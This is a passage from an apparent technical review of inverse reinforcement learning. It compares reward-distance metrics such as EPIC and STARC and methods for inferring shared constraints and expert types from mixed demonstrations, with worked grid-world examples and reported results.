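| **2, 0, 1, 1** | 88% | 2.00 | 0 |
| **2, 0, 0, 0** | 88% | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| **1, −1, 0, −2.4** | 88% | 2.40 | 0.48 |
| **0.1, −0.1, 0, 0** | 55% | 1.27 | 0 |

The last reward is the only one that changes the expert's behaviour on this grid, yet it is the closest to the true reward in straight-line distance. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two rewards can be far apart and rank every policy the same way, or very close and rank them in opposite orders. For example, a tiny reward and its negative are almost equal but lead to opposite behaviour.

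### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts each reward into a standard form that removes potential shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s and s′ are the states before and after action a, while S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

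On a terrain grid where each move earns the reward of the tile it enters, the standard form is each tile's reward minus the average tile reward, so adding a constant to every weight leaves the EPIC distance at 0. The distances in the table count every tile equally, including the water. If the comparison left out the water, the distance of 0.48 for the wrong water weight would fall to 0. That would be a fairer score for a method that could not learn the weight, but it would hide what an agent might do if the water became permitted.

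Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to compare rewards across different transition rules. In their example, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A while it can. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite. Testing the agent only while A is reachable would miss this error, but comparing the rewards directly can reveal it.

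EPIC also considers transitions that are impossible on the original grid. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. It proposes a method that takes the transition rule into account.

STARC, or Standardised Reward Comparison, also uses the transition rule. It puts each reward into a standard form for a particular environment, divides that form by its size, and measures the distance between the results. Two rewards have a distance of 0 only if they rank all policies the same way in that environment. If the centre of the six-path grid is a wall, every reward in the table has a STARC distance of 0 from the true one, including the reward with weights of 2 for grass and 0 for rock. That reward has an EPIC distance of 0.35 because it could lead to different behaviour on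 another map.

Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, the reward an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward function. They argue that EPIC provides neither bound under their definition of regret, and in their experiments STARC tracked regret more closely than EPIC did.

Both distances ignore the strength of a preference, which matters when experts are noisy. In the table's last row, the preference is ten times too weak and the expert takes the grass path in only 55% of runs, but EPIC and STARC are both 0. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy policies that the true and learned rewards produce, which would detect this error. It is about 0.26 nats per run for this reward. The paper places this measure between a weaker one, which checks only whether the best actions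 perform well, and a stronger one, which compares the numerical values.

Researchers still use EPIC widely to evaluate learned rewards. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses it as the main metric of a benchmark, and *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to compare rewards from vision-language models with the true rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead compares how two rewards rank a varied set of trajectories, partly because training a policy for each reward would take too much computation.

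A small EPIC distance does not reliably identify the reward that works best in practice. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared four methods that repeatedly revise a reward, using ten seeds on each of 14 simulated control tasks. The correlation between a reward's EPIC distance from the reference and its rank on the benchmark was −0.08 on one group of tasks and +0.08 on the other. This result is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' theory, which limits how badly an agent can do with a reward close to the true one but allows that a distant reward may also produce good behaviour on a particular task.

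## Experts who share limits but want different things

A permitted tile can look forbidden because no expert had a reason to go there. One remedy is to collect demonstrations from types of expert whose rewards differ enough to send them to different places. The grass-lover and the rock-lover on the six-path grid go to very different places, but they would go to nearly the same places if their reward weights were ten times smaller.

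The experts' behaviour needs to differ, not just their rewards. For example, an expert with weights of +2 for grass and −2 for rock has a different reward from the original grass-preferring expert, but it takes the same path even more often.

### What a second type of expert adds

When every grass-lover run takes the grass path, one rock-lover run along the rock path leaves the centre as the only unvisited tile. Ten more runs by the stronger grass-lover would have only a 17% chance of doing this, because that expert takes the rock path in fewer than 2% of its runs.

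When experts want different things, the places they avoid can also reveal more about their shared limits. If the designer forbade the rock corner instead of the centre, the grass-lover's runs would provide little evidence of the ban, because it rarely goes there anyway. If the corner were open, the rock-lover would pass through it in 38% of its runs, so the chance of ten runs all missing it would be less than 1%.

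When more types of expert avoid a tile, dislike becomes a less likely explanation. Suppose a tile has a 10% chance of being forbidden, and each expert type has an independent 10% chance of disliking it enough to stay away. Types that don't dislike the tile would cross it unless it was forbidden. When one type avoids the tile, the probability that it is forbidden rises to 53%. With two types it is 92%, and with three it is 99%. More runs by the first type alone would leave the probability at 53%, because they would only confirm that this type stays away.

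That calculation depends on the dislikes being independent. If every type of expert dislikes water, they will all avoid a puddle even when it is permitted. Adding types that differ only in their tastes for grass and rock will not show whether water is banned or just disliked.

This help depends on the designer choosing types that together cover the map, as the two on the six-path grid do. On the six-by-six grid of Shah and colleagues, neither type visited certain permitted tiles, including a normal one at the top right, and the method classified those tiles as forbidden. A designer could add a third type that prefers to walk there, but a researcher with a fixed set of traffic or hospital records could not add new types.

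Tran and colleagues tested whether which agents visit a state matters more than how many visits it gets. Their method infers rewards, not limits, and treats each agent's choices as a blend of a few shared patterns. They deleted records of the agents that revealed most about one pattern from selected states, and deleted the same number of records from matched states without singling out those agents. Errors in estimating that pattern grew steadily as more records were deleted and were larger than in the matched states. The other patterns showed little of this extra error.

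A method that pools records also needs to account for differences between agents. In the same study, methods that treated all the records as coming from one agent did poorly. Even the best method had only moderate success on the FourRooms task. With 128 agents and 500 decisions from each, its inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.53 with the true ones in states that the agent in question had never visited, compared with 0.39 for a method that treated each agent alone.

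### Why a single task makes the limits too strict

A kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Kim, Swamy and colleagues use this example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* to explain why limits learned from several tasks should be more accurate than limits learned from one. Their method is given each task's own reward and infers the constraint that all the tasks share.

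The method alternates between two steps. It first finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint, then changes the constraint to penalise that policy as heavily as possible compared with the expert's. Over many rounds, the constraint comes to forbid high-reward behaviour that the expert avoided.

With a single task, this procedure can forbid far too many states. Researchers commonly add randomness to the learner's policy, which gives it a chance of reaching every state. The second step then scores better by forbidding any state the expert did not visit, whether or not it is dangerous. Adding tasks helps because the same constraint has to allow what the experts did in every task.

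The six-path grid shows the effect. In a simplified version of the second step, a tile's score is the percentage of the learner's runs that cross it minus the percentage of the expert's runs that do. A positive score counts towards forbidding the tile. In the table, the learner begins with every tile open, the grass-lover always takes the grass path and the rock-lover always takes the rock path.

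| Tile | Score from the grass task alone | Average score from both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Centre (water)** | +56 | +56 |
| **Middle left** | +33 | 0 |
| **Bottom middle** | +33 | 0 |
| **Rock corner** | +5 | −28 |

The grass task alone favours forbidding all four unvisited tiles. With both tasks, only the centre still has a positive score.

Kim and colleagues made this comparison in a simulated maze. A four-legged robot could walk through the walls but received a penalty for every step inside one. Each of the ten tasks had its goal in a different cell of the rightmost column. Their maps of the results divide the maze into a ten-by-ten grid with 36 wall cells.

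| Source of the constraint | Wall cells missed | Open cells declared to be wall |
|---|---|---|
| **One task** | 0 | 15 |
| **Average of ten single-task networks** | 0 | 16 |
| **Strictest of the ten networks for each cell** | 0 | 33 |
| **One network trained on all ten tasks** | 0 | 0 |

The false walls in the single-task map cover seven of the ten goals. Averaging ten such maps does not help, probably because it gives a guess the same weight as an observation. One visit proves that a cell is open, but nine networks trained without that visit can outweigh the one trained with it. A single network trained on all the tasks has every visit in its training data.

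This choice of tasks was again favourable, since the goals fill the whole right-hand column. A strong assumption about the form of the limit can reduce the variety of tasks needed. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues recovered a robot's speed limit from a single task by considering only constraints linear in its speed.

They also ask how many tasks a method would need. For limits on average cost, they give a condition that determines the constraint exactly, up to its scale. It requires as many expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 500 on a ten-by-ten grid with five actions. The limit must also keep every expert from earning a higher reward, and no policy may be a blend of the others.

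They consider this too demanding and prove a weaker guarantee. If future tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, enough training tasks will produce a constraint that works well on average. The number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but with the square of the length of a run. The constraint can still fail on a rare task that gives an agent a reason to go somewhere no training task led.

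### Staying within what experts have done

Lindner and colleagues remove the demanding requirement of knowing every expert's reward. Their method relies on the demonstrations being safe and on the fact that, under limits on average cost, any blend of safe policies is also safe.

Suppose a hidden rule lets an agent visit tile A and tile B in at most 30% of its runs each. One expert avoids both tiles. A second visits only A, in 30% of its runs, and a third visits only B, also in 30%. An agent that copies the second expert in half its runs and the third in the other half visits each tile in 15% of its runs, which obeys the rule.

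The same reasoning covers every limit of this kind. If two policies have average costs J₁ and J₂, neither above the threshold ξ, an agent that follows the first in a share λ of its runs has an average cost of

λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂ ≤ ξ

The method's safe set is therefore the convex hull of the demonstrated behaviour, which contains every blend of the demonstrations. On a plot of visits to A against visits to B, the three experts are three points and the hull is the triangle between them. Each side of the triangle is a straight line, so the method can turn it into a limit on a weighted sum of visits. A standard planner then looks for the best policy for a new reward within those limits. The method works even if the experts are bad at their tasks, as long as they are safe.

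The triangle contains only half of what the rule permits. The rule lets an agent visit both tiles in 30% of its runs, but no blend of the three experts does so. If a new task gives a reward of 1 for each tile visited, the best policy in the triangle averages 0.3 per run, while the best permitted policy averages 0.6. A fourth expert that wanted both tiles would supply the missing corner, but more experts that wanted only A would not enlarge the triangle.

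Lindner and colleagues prove that this loss disappears as demonstrations accumulate, provided that the experts act optimally and their rewards come from the same distribution as the new reward. This is because the demonstrations eventually include every corner that matters, but that may take a great many demonstrations. Ten tiles with separate caps would give a region with 1,024 corners. Under the worst-case bound for that many corners, it would take about 95,000 demonstrations to reduce the chance of any loss to 10%.

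Kim and colleagues object that an agent restricted to replaying earlier behaviour may do very badly on a new task. However, without further information, no larger set of policies is certain to be safe. Lindner and colleagues show that, for any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and limits would make all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe. The multi-task method can permit more because it is also given the rewards and a class of plausible constraints.

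An agent that stays within the convex hull avoids every tile that no expert entered, because no blend of the experts enters those tiles either. Likelihood methods are designed to rule out the trivial solution of forbidding every unvisited tile, while the convex hull method accepts it for the sake of safety.

### Three tests on ten-by-ten grids

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on their random grids, where the limits cap visits to certain tiles but don't forbid them. In one setting, the agent stayed on the same grid and received a new reward from the same distribution. In another, the goal tiles moved. In the last, the demonstrations came from a grid where 20% of actions were random, and the agent acted on one without that randomness.

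They compared the convex hull with three methods based on inferred rewards:

- One inferred a reward from each demonstration and added the average to the new reward.
- Another divided each inferred reward into a personal part and a penalty shared by all the experts.
- The last received the experts' true rewards and inferred only the shared penalty.

They also included an idealised form of imitation that stored the experts' exact policies and used whichever one earned the most under the new reward.

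The convex hull method produced safe policies in all three settings and approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The reward-based methods were unsafe, though they came closest to safety when neither the goals nor the grid changed. In that setting, the method that knew the true rewards earned high rewards but broke the limits. The other two became safe after enough demonstrations but earned less than the best safe policy.

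Imitation matched the convex hull exactly in the first two settings because total reward on these grids is a weighted sum of visits. Such a sum reaches its maximum over a convex hull at a corner, and every corner is one of the demonstrations. On an unchanged grid, both methods therefore choose the best demonstrated policy, so these two settings cannot show that inferring limits works better than remembering what the experts did.

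The methods' results differed once the randomness was removed, and imitation became unsafe. For example, suppose a rule caps visits to a tile at 40% of runs. On a slippery grid, an expert might aim for the tile in half its runs and miss one time in five, so it reaches the tile in exactly 40% of runs. If the grid stops being slippery, the same policy reaches the tile in 50% of runs and breaks the rule. An agent that has learned the cap can replan and aim for the tile less often.

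If a method estimates the experts' average behaviour from a limited number of runs, the hull can extend slightly past the true limits, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

### Other ways for experts to differ

Researchers have also studied groups of experts that share something other than their limits. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, give each expert a slightly different version of one underlying reward. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that agree on what each moral value means but weigh the values differently. Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, study experts that want the same thing but have different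 limits.

| Work | What the experts share | How they differ | What the method looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues, Kim and colleagues | Limits | Rewards | The shared limits |
| Noothigattu and colleagues | An underlying reward | Random variations on it | A good policy for the underlying reward |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | The meaning of each value | The weight of each value | The meanings and the weights |
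| Qiao and colleagues | A reward | Limits | Each type's own limits |

Noothigattu and colleagues exclude widely divergent experts because combining them might not give coherent behaviour. For example, an agent that matches the combined feature counts of the grass-lover and the rock-lover takes each path half the time. Under either expert's weights, the agent earns 0 on average, while that expert earns 0.76.

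Averaging works better when experts want similar things. Matching their average feature counts gives a policy about as good as copying a randomly chosen expert, and this is close to the best policy if the experts differ only slightly. The proof requires many experts, for example about 106,000 with four features, a discount factor of 0.9, 95% confidence and an allowed error of one unit of reward.

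In the worst case, no method can do better than this random copying, even with unlimited data. Noothigattu and colleagues construct an example in which the variations divide the experts equally among three actions. Two underlying rewards with different best actions both produce this split, so the demonstrations don't determine which reward is true.

The value systems that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues study are sets of weights, much like the weights for grass and rock. Their method must also learn what each value means in a given setting, partly from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. They test it in two simulations. The first is a firefighting scenario where the meanings are especially hard to learn. In the second, drivers choose routes on a road network inspired by Shanghai's, and the weights are hard to learn because the values are correlated. If the quickest road were always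 the cheapest too, for example, a driver's choice would not show which mattered more. Terrain grids avoid both difficulties because the designer supplies the features and gives each tile exactly one terrain.

Another problem arises when experts have different limits. Trucks and cars need to keep different distances from the vehicle in front, as Qiao and colleagues point out, so a single rule would be wrong for at least one of them. A method that looks for tiles nobody enters will miss a tile that is forbidden to one type of expert if another type crosses it.

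Qiao and colleagues tested their method on four seven-by-seven maps, three with two types of constraint and one with three. All the experts tried to reach the end point in as few steps as possible while avoiding their own forbidden tiles. Two methods with no step for telling the experts apart recovered only one type of constraint on each map. Another tried to identify experts from single state-action pairs, and its agents did not always reach the end point. Qiao and colleagues' method sorts whole trajectories into groups and infers a separate constraint for each group, and its routes closely resembled the experts'.

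This design and the shared-limits design can lead to different explanations of the same data. Suppose an agent on the six-path grid has no terrain preferences but is banned from entering the centre or the rock corner. It takes the grass path every time. The grass-lover takes that path in 88% of its runs, so ten runs along it are only about 3.6 times as likely under the ban on rock as under the preference for grass. A method that assumes shared limits would infer the preference, while one that assumes a shared reward would infer the ban. A single run along the rock path would rule out the ban, but a grass-lover with weights of +2 and −2 takes that path only about once in 56 runs.

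## Sorting mixed demonstrations by expert type

Shah and colleagues shuffle the runs and remove their labels, so their method has to work out which expert type produced each run, what each type likes and which tiles are forbidden. These unknowns depend on one another, because the runs would be easy to sort if the weights describing each type's preferences were known, and those weights would be easy to fit if the runs were already sorted.

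*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) addresses this with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure for data with missing labels. EM starts with a guess at the weights, uses it to sort the runs, refits the weights to the sorted runs, and repeats. Shah and colleagues add a search for shared constraints to each round.

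### The steps of the mixture method

In a mixture model, the probability of a run is an average over the types, weighted by how common each type is:

P(run) = m₁ × P(run | C, w₁) + m₂ × P(run | C, w₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two types' shares of the runs, w₁ and w₂ are their reward weights, and C is the set of forbidden tiles that both types obey. The maximum entropy model gives each probability on the right, and its partition function excludes routes through C.

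The method starts with random weights, equal shares and no forbidden tiles. It then repeats four steps until the likelihood of the demonstrations stops changing.

1. For each run, calculate the probability that each type produced it, known as that type's responsibility for the run. This is the type's term in the formula divided by the whole sum.
2. Set each type's share to its average responsibility.
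3. Move each type's weights one step along the usual maximum entropy gradient, counting each run in proportion to the type's responsibility for it.
4. Among the tiles that no run visits, find the one that would raise the log-likelihood most if forbidden. If the gain per run is above the threshold, forbid the tile and look for another. Otherwise, start the next round.

On the six-path grid, with the water closed and the correct weights, the grass-lover has a responsibility of 88% for a run along the grass path, so the run counts 88% towards the update of the grass-lover's weights and 12% towards the rock-lover's. The weights have to start at random because two types with identical weights and equal shares would have equal responsibility for every run, receive the same updates and remain identical.

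Forbidding a tile changes the predictions for both types. Suppose that, with the tile open, a share p₁ of the first type's runs and p₂ of the second's would cross it. Forbidding it then raises the log-likelihood of a run by

log( r₁ / (1 − p₁) + r₂ / (1 − p₂) )

where r₁ and r₂ are the two types' responsibilities for that run.

Shah and colleagues require a shared constraint to improve the fit for all types at once. This requirement doesn't rule out any unvisited tile, so only the threshold limits the search. Because neither p₁ nor p₂ can be negative, forbidding an unvisited tile never makes a run less likely under either type. The same is true under a single known reward.

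The threshold applies to the average gain, so one type can supply nearly all of that gain. Suppose the designer forbids the rock corner of the six-path grid and leaves the centre open. If the method has sorted the runs correctly, forbidding the corner gains 0.48 nats per run for the rock-lover but 0.05 for the grass-lover, an average of 0.27. With a threshold of 0.1, the method forbids the corner for both types, although the grass-lover's runs contain hardly any evidence of a ban. A rule that required 0.1 nats from each type would test whether the limit is shared, but in this case it would reject a true constraint.

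The method also starts forbidding tiles in the first round, when the weights are only one step from their random starting values. It never reopens a tile, so any tile it wrongly forbids in that round stays forbidden.

### Results on the terrain grid

On the six-by-six grid, the method correctly identified water as a constraint, though it also inferred false constraints on unvisited tiles. It gave the grass-lover a positive weight for grass and a negative one for rock, and gave the rock-lover the reverse. Behaviour depends mainly on the differences between terrain weights, so the reliable part of this result is that each type ranks its favourite terrain above the other type's favourite.

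Invented constraints were most common with a single demonstration. They became rarer with more demonstrations, then levelled off once further runs mostly revisited the same tiles. This happened at all four thresholds tested.

With 20 demonstrations, the false positive rate rose slightly as the grid grew from five-by-five to ten-by-ten, which Shah and colleagues attribute to thinner coverage. The threshold probably helped keep the increase small. A larger grid has more routes, so a smaller share of the model's predicted runs tends to cross each unvisited tile, and more of these tiles fall below the threshold. Real forbidden tiles can go unreported for the same reason.

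Longer runs increase the computing time. When the runs wandered for about five times the width of the grid, the method took about 0.4 seconds on the smallest grid and nearly 4.7 seconds on the largest. With direct runs, it took about a third as long on the largest grid.

On a five-by-five grid, Shah and colleagues compared the method with the greedy search for a single known reward and with the neural method of Anwar and colleagues. Multiplying the map error by 25 gives the equivalent number of wrong tiles.

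| Method | Map error | Wrong tiles out of 25 | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixture method** | 0.027 | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| **Greedy search** | 0.25 | 6 | 0.29 |
| **Neural method** | 0.36 | 9 | 8.90 |

### How much the types contribute

Shah and colleagues present modelling expert types as a major advantage of their method, since neither of the other methods does it. They also tested it more directly with an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. They gave the same pooled runs to a version with two types and a version with one, kept the other settings the same, and repeated this with 50 sets of demonstrations. The threshold was 0.05, and each version ran for ten rounds. The table gives averages ± standard deviations.

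| | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| **Map error** | 0.0267 ± 0.0376 | 0.0233 ± 0.0324 |
| **Precision** | 0.857 ± 0.176 | 0.869 ± 0.157 |
| **Recall** | 0.935 ± 0.141 | 0.955 ± 0.109 |
| **F1** | 0.891 ± 0.155 | 0.907 ± 0.129 |
| **Log-likelihood per run** | −203.732 ± 0.146 | −203.699 ± 0.156 |

The scores are consistent with a six-by-six grid with four forbidden tiles. On such a grid, the one-type version would have inferred 35 false constraints and missed 13 real ones across all 50 repetitions. The two-type version would have inferred 33 false constraints and missed 9 real ones, which is six fewer errors out of 1,800 tiles.

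The one-type version therefore has most of the advantage over the other methods. Its map error is 0.0267, against 0.25 for the greedy search, and adding the second type lowers it only to 0.0233. The comparison is approximate because the scores in the ablation don't fit a five-by-five grid.

Shah and colleagues conclude that adding a second expert type helps explain the pooled data. They call the increase in likelihood systematic and statistically significant, but say only that the effect on the map scores is in a favourable direction. They use the one-type version to check what the mixture adds, not to replace the full method.

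A better fit is weak evidence for a second type, because a two-type model can always fit at least as well as a one-type model by giving both types the same weights. The improvement was also small, at 0.033 nats per run, or 0.66 nats over 20 runs, which makes the data about twice as likely. The second type adds five numbers to fit (four terrain weights and a share). Under the Akaike information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, each added number must improve the fit by one nat. At this rate, justifying the second type would take about 150 runs, even though the designer knows it exists.

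The difference may be small because the two types had little time to separate. Ten rounds give each type only ten gradient steps, and the method may have chosen most of its forbidden tiles before the weights had moved far. Both versions would then make many of the same decisions.

The ablation also leaves out the task where a single type is bound to do badly, because one set of weights cannot rank grass above rock for one expert and rock above grass for another. Comparing the recovered preferences, or how well each version predicts an individual expert, would probably favour two types much more clearly. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a driving simulator, where a person imitated four styles of driver, such as one who avoided collisions but did not mind leaving the road. They found that a learner that sorted the earlier runs earned more, under the current driver's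 reward, than one that pooled them all.

### What else could explain the gap

The greedy search may have done badly because of the reward it used. Shah and colleagues describe the expert's reward as completely known in advance, but two experts with opposite tastes don't share a single reward. If the search used the grass-lover's weights, it would predict that every run heads for grass, so a grass tile that happened to be unvisited would look forbidden. If the reward only penalised distance, the search would predict runs spread across all the shortest routes, and many unvisited tiles would look forbidden.

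The one-type version has no such problem, because it fits a compromise set of weights to the pooled runs. Learning any reward from the data may therefore matter more than learning two. Giving the greedy search the one-type version's learned weights and the same threshold would test this directly. If the search's error then fell to about 0.03, the gap would not be due to types.

The two rival methods' scores are also poor in absolute terms. A map with no water marked would have scored better than both if six or fewer of the 25 tiles were water. Giving every tile a value of 0.5 would produce an error of 0.25, well below the neural method's 0.36. The poor scores may be due as much to the settings or too little training as to any inability to handle different expert types.

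### A grid that one type cannot explain

The six-path grid could not show whether types matter either, because each run contains only one choice, between the grass path and the rock path. In a balanced set, half the runs take each path. Two types with opposite preferences would produce this split, but so would a single type with no preference. If the two types' preferences are equal and opposite, their strength does not change the predicted split, so the data could not determine the weights.

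A method can tell expert types apart when a run contains several choices, because an expert that chooses grass once is likely to choose it again. If each run passed through two such grids in a row, the grass-lover and rock-lover would each repeat their first choice in 79% of runs, compared with 50% for a single type without a preference.

For the expert types to matter for the constraints too, the designer needs to include a compromise route that suits none of them. This grid has one, and every tile on that route is permitted.

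| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | start | grass | grass |
| **Middle** | normal | normal | normal |
| **Bottom** | rock | rock | goal |

The agent again moves only right or down. The upper route crosses two grass tiles and the lower route two rock tiles. The compromise route goes right, down, down and right, and crosses one of each, passing through the centre. Its feature counts are exactly halfway between those of the other two routes, so its reward is also halfway between theirs under any set of weights. In the maximum entropy model, this means that

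P(compromise) = √( P(upper) × P(lower) )

If the upper and lower routes are equally popular, a model with a single expert type must give the compromise route the same probability as each of them. Its best fit gives each of the three routes a probability of one third. A strong preference for both grass and rock can rule out the other routes through the centre, which cross less of these terrains, but no weights can rule out the compromise route.

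Suppose the two types of expert have strong preferences, with weights of +6 for their favourite terrain and −6 for the other. Each type crosses the centre tile in about 0.25% of runs, so there is a 95% chance that none of 20 runs does. The one-type version predicts that at least a third of runs will cross it. If none does, forbidding the tile gains 0.41 nats per run, and the method wrongly adds a constraint at any threshold below that. A higher threshold would prevent this mistake, but the method would then miss any real forbidden tile that fewer than a third of runs would otherwise cross. With the correct weights for two types, the gain is only 0.0025 nats per run and the tile stays open.

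The likelihood would not reveal the one-type version's mistake, because a single type with the centre closed takes each of the two remaining routes half the time, which fits the data as well as the correct answer does. A designer can fix this by joining two copies of the grid, with the goal of the first as the start of the second. The one-type version then closes both centres but still predicts that half the runs will switch between grass and rock. Almost none do, so after 20 runs the data are about a million times as likely under two types as under one.

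The mixture method of Shah and colleagues could fail this test even with the right number of types. If the weights start near zero, all six routes through each copy look about equally likely, and four of them cross the centre. Forbidding the centre tile then improves the fit by about 1.1 nats. Unless the first gradient step is very large, the method will forbid the tile before it has learned that there are two types, and will never remove that constraint. One remedy would be to recheck every constraint in each round and drop those that no longer improve the fit by more than the threshold.

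In Qiao and colleagues' work, where the types obey different limits, the method re-sorts the runs and updates the constraints in every round. To test whether it could recover from a bad start, they assigned the wrong type to 20% of the runs in the first round. These errors had no significant effect on the final performance. Their grids also show differences between methods more clearly than the terrain grid does, because no single set of limits fits all the types.

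### When nobody knows the number of types

Like the original EM method, the mixture method needs the number of types in advance. Shah and colleagues warn that choosing too few can force different behaviours into one distorted reward, while choosing too many can split one behaviour into redundant groups. They suggest inferring the number from the data instead.

Allowing more expert types than the demonstrations contain can be harmless. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested their method on a five-by-five grid with puddles, where one expert avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. They gave it 12 runs and allowed five types. The method produced two distinct policies and three copies of them. It assigned the clear runs to the right expert and divided the ambiguous ones between types. Some runs were ambiguous because an expert that ignores puddles may still miss them by chance.

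EM can recover rewards more accurately when it is allowed more types than there really are. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, tested it on a simulated highway with three kinds of driver. An agent following the inferred reward instead of the true one would lose an average of 4.53 in reward with three types allowed, and 0.89 with six. With three, EM used only 2.2 groups on average, probably because it can get stuck on a poor solution near its starting point. Spare types give it more chances to start near a good one. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, address the same problem by grouping runs with similar features and starting EM from those groups.

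Choi and Kim's own method infers the number of types from the runs, using a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves room for another group. When the method updates a run's group, the prior chance of joining an existing group is proportional to the number of runs already in it, and that of starting a new one is proportional to a setting α. The method then weights these chances by how well each group's reward explains the run. On the highway, it found between 3.1 and 3.3 groups on average and reduced the loss to about 0.35. It also did better than EM on an eight-by-eight grid with three reward functions, whether EM was allowed three, six or nine types. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a similar idea to EM by allowing each run to be assigned to an existing type or one new type.

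The user still has to choose α, and this choice builds in an assumption about the number of types. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, set it to 5 for a test with 20 runs. Under a Dirichlet process with this setting, the expected number of types in 20 runs is about 8.5 before any behaviour is observed.

The test used a ten-by-ten grid with coloured objects, where one type of expert sought red objects and avoided blue ones, and the other did the opposite. After 500 rounds, which took 134 seconds, the method had found two types and sorted every demonstration correctly. In a separate trial with the same settings that stopped after 300 rounds, it produced three groups.

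Sorting was less accurate with a third type, which liked black objects. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect result and about 0 for a random one, was 0.58. The researchers then discovered that the grid contained no blue objects, so the blue-lover was only avoiding red. Of 20 other random layouts, only one had red, blue and black objects together. On that layout the score was 0.48, because the blue-lover and the black-lover still often went to the same places, and the method kept merging them. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that designers should check whether types behave differently on the actual map, since different reward weights don't guarantee that they will.

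Mone, Oliehoek and Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated robots to measure how much setting the wrong number of types worsens sorting. They tested Ess-InfoGAIL, an existing method with a fixed number of types. On a one-legged robot with three types of behaviour, its adjusted Rand index was 1.00 when set to three types, 0.36 with six and 0.13 with twelve.

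Mone and colleagues' own method groups runs by how similar the movements are, without considering rewards, then fits a reward to each group. It sorted the one-legged robot's runs perfectly without knowing the number of types. But on a robot arm with six types of behaviour, it found twelve groups, because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way. They regard these as real differences in strategy that the designers had overlooked. The split is a problem for inferring preferences, though, because a reward fitted to one elbow position penalises the other even when the expert's goal does not depend on it. On a terrain grid, the same approach could treat two routes to the same patch of grass as two different preferences.

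Other methods define types differently or do without them. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns a reward to each step instead of each run, so an expert can change its aim partway through a run, although the method still uses a fixed set of rewards. Tran and colleagues use blends instead of separate types, but their method requires knowing which agent produced each record. Lindner and colleagues don't need to sort experts by type, because their convex hull doesn't depend on why the experts behaved as they did.

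*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a study that applied EM sorting to real records, dividing students into groups from data on their learning behaviour. The study described each state with 17 discrete features, and the paper notes that most methods of this kind cannot handle large, continuous state spaces.

When a method infers constraints as well as preferences, using too few types can make it treat a compromise route as forbidden when the route simply suits none of the experts. Using too many can make it miss a real constraint. Each type may then cover only a handful of nearly identical runs, and its weights can grow until preferences alone explain why those runs avoided a tile. On the six-path grid, forbidding the water gains 0.83 nats per run if the model gives the types weights of +1 and −1, but only 0.18 nats with weights of +3 and −3,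 and 0.03 with +5 and −5. The last gain is below the threshold of 0.05 used in the ablation, so a method that had exaggerated the experts' preferences this much would not forbid the water.

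## When the experts are scripted from the method's own assumptions

Shah and colleagues use the maximum entropy model both to generate the experts' runs on their terrain grid and to explain them. The method's assumption about how experts choose is therefore exactly right on the grid, but nobody knows how closely it describes the choices of drivers or patients.

Researchers who study inverse problems, which involve reasoning back from observations to their causes, call this practice an "inverse crime". Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, credits the term to a textbook by Colton and Kress, who warn that using the same model to generate and interpret artificial data makes the problem trivial. They want the data to come from a program with "no connection" to the one under test. Kaipio and Somersalo (2005), in *Statistical and Computational Inverse Problems*, describe the mistake as believing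 the computational model is exact, which leads to unrealistically good results.

In physics, researchers often worry about numerical mismatches. For example, one test in *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains a method on wave data computed with one numerical scheme, then has it interpret data from less precise schemes. On a small grid, a program can calculate every probability exactly, so it matters more whether the experts behave as the method assumes.

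### What a same-model test can establish

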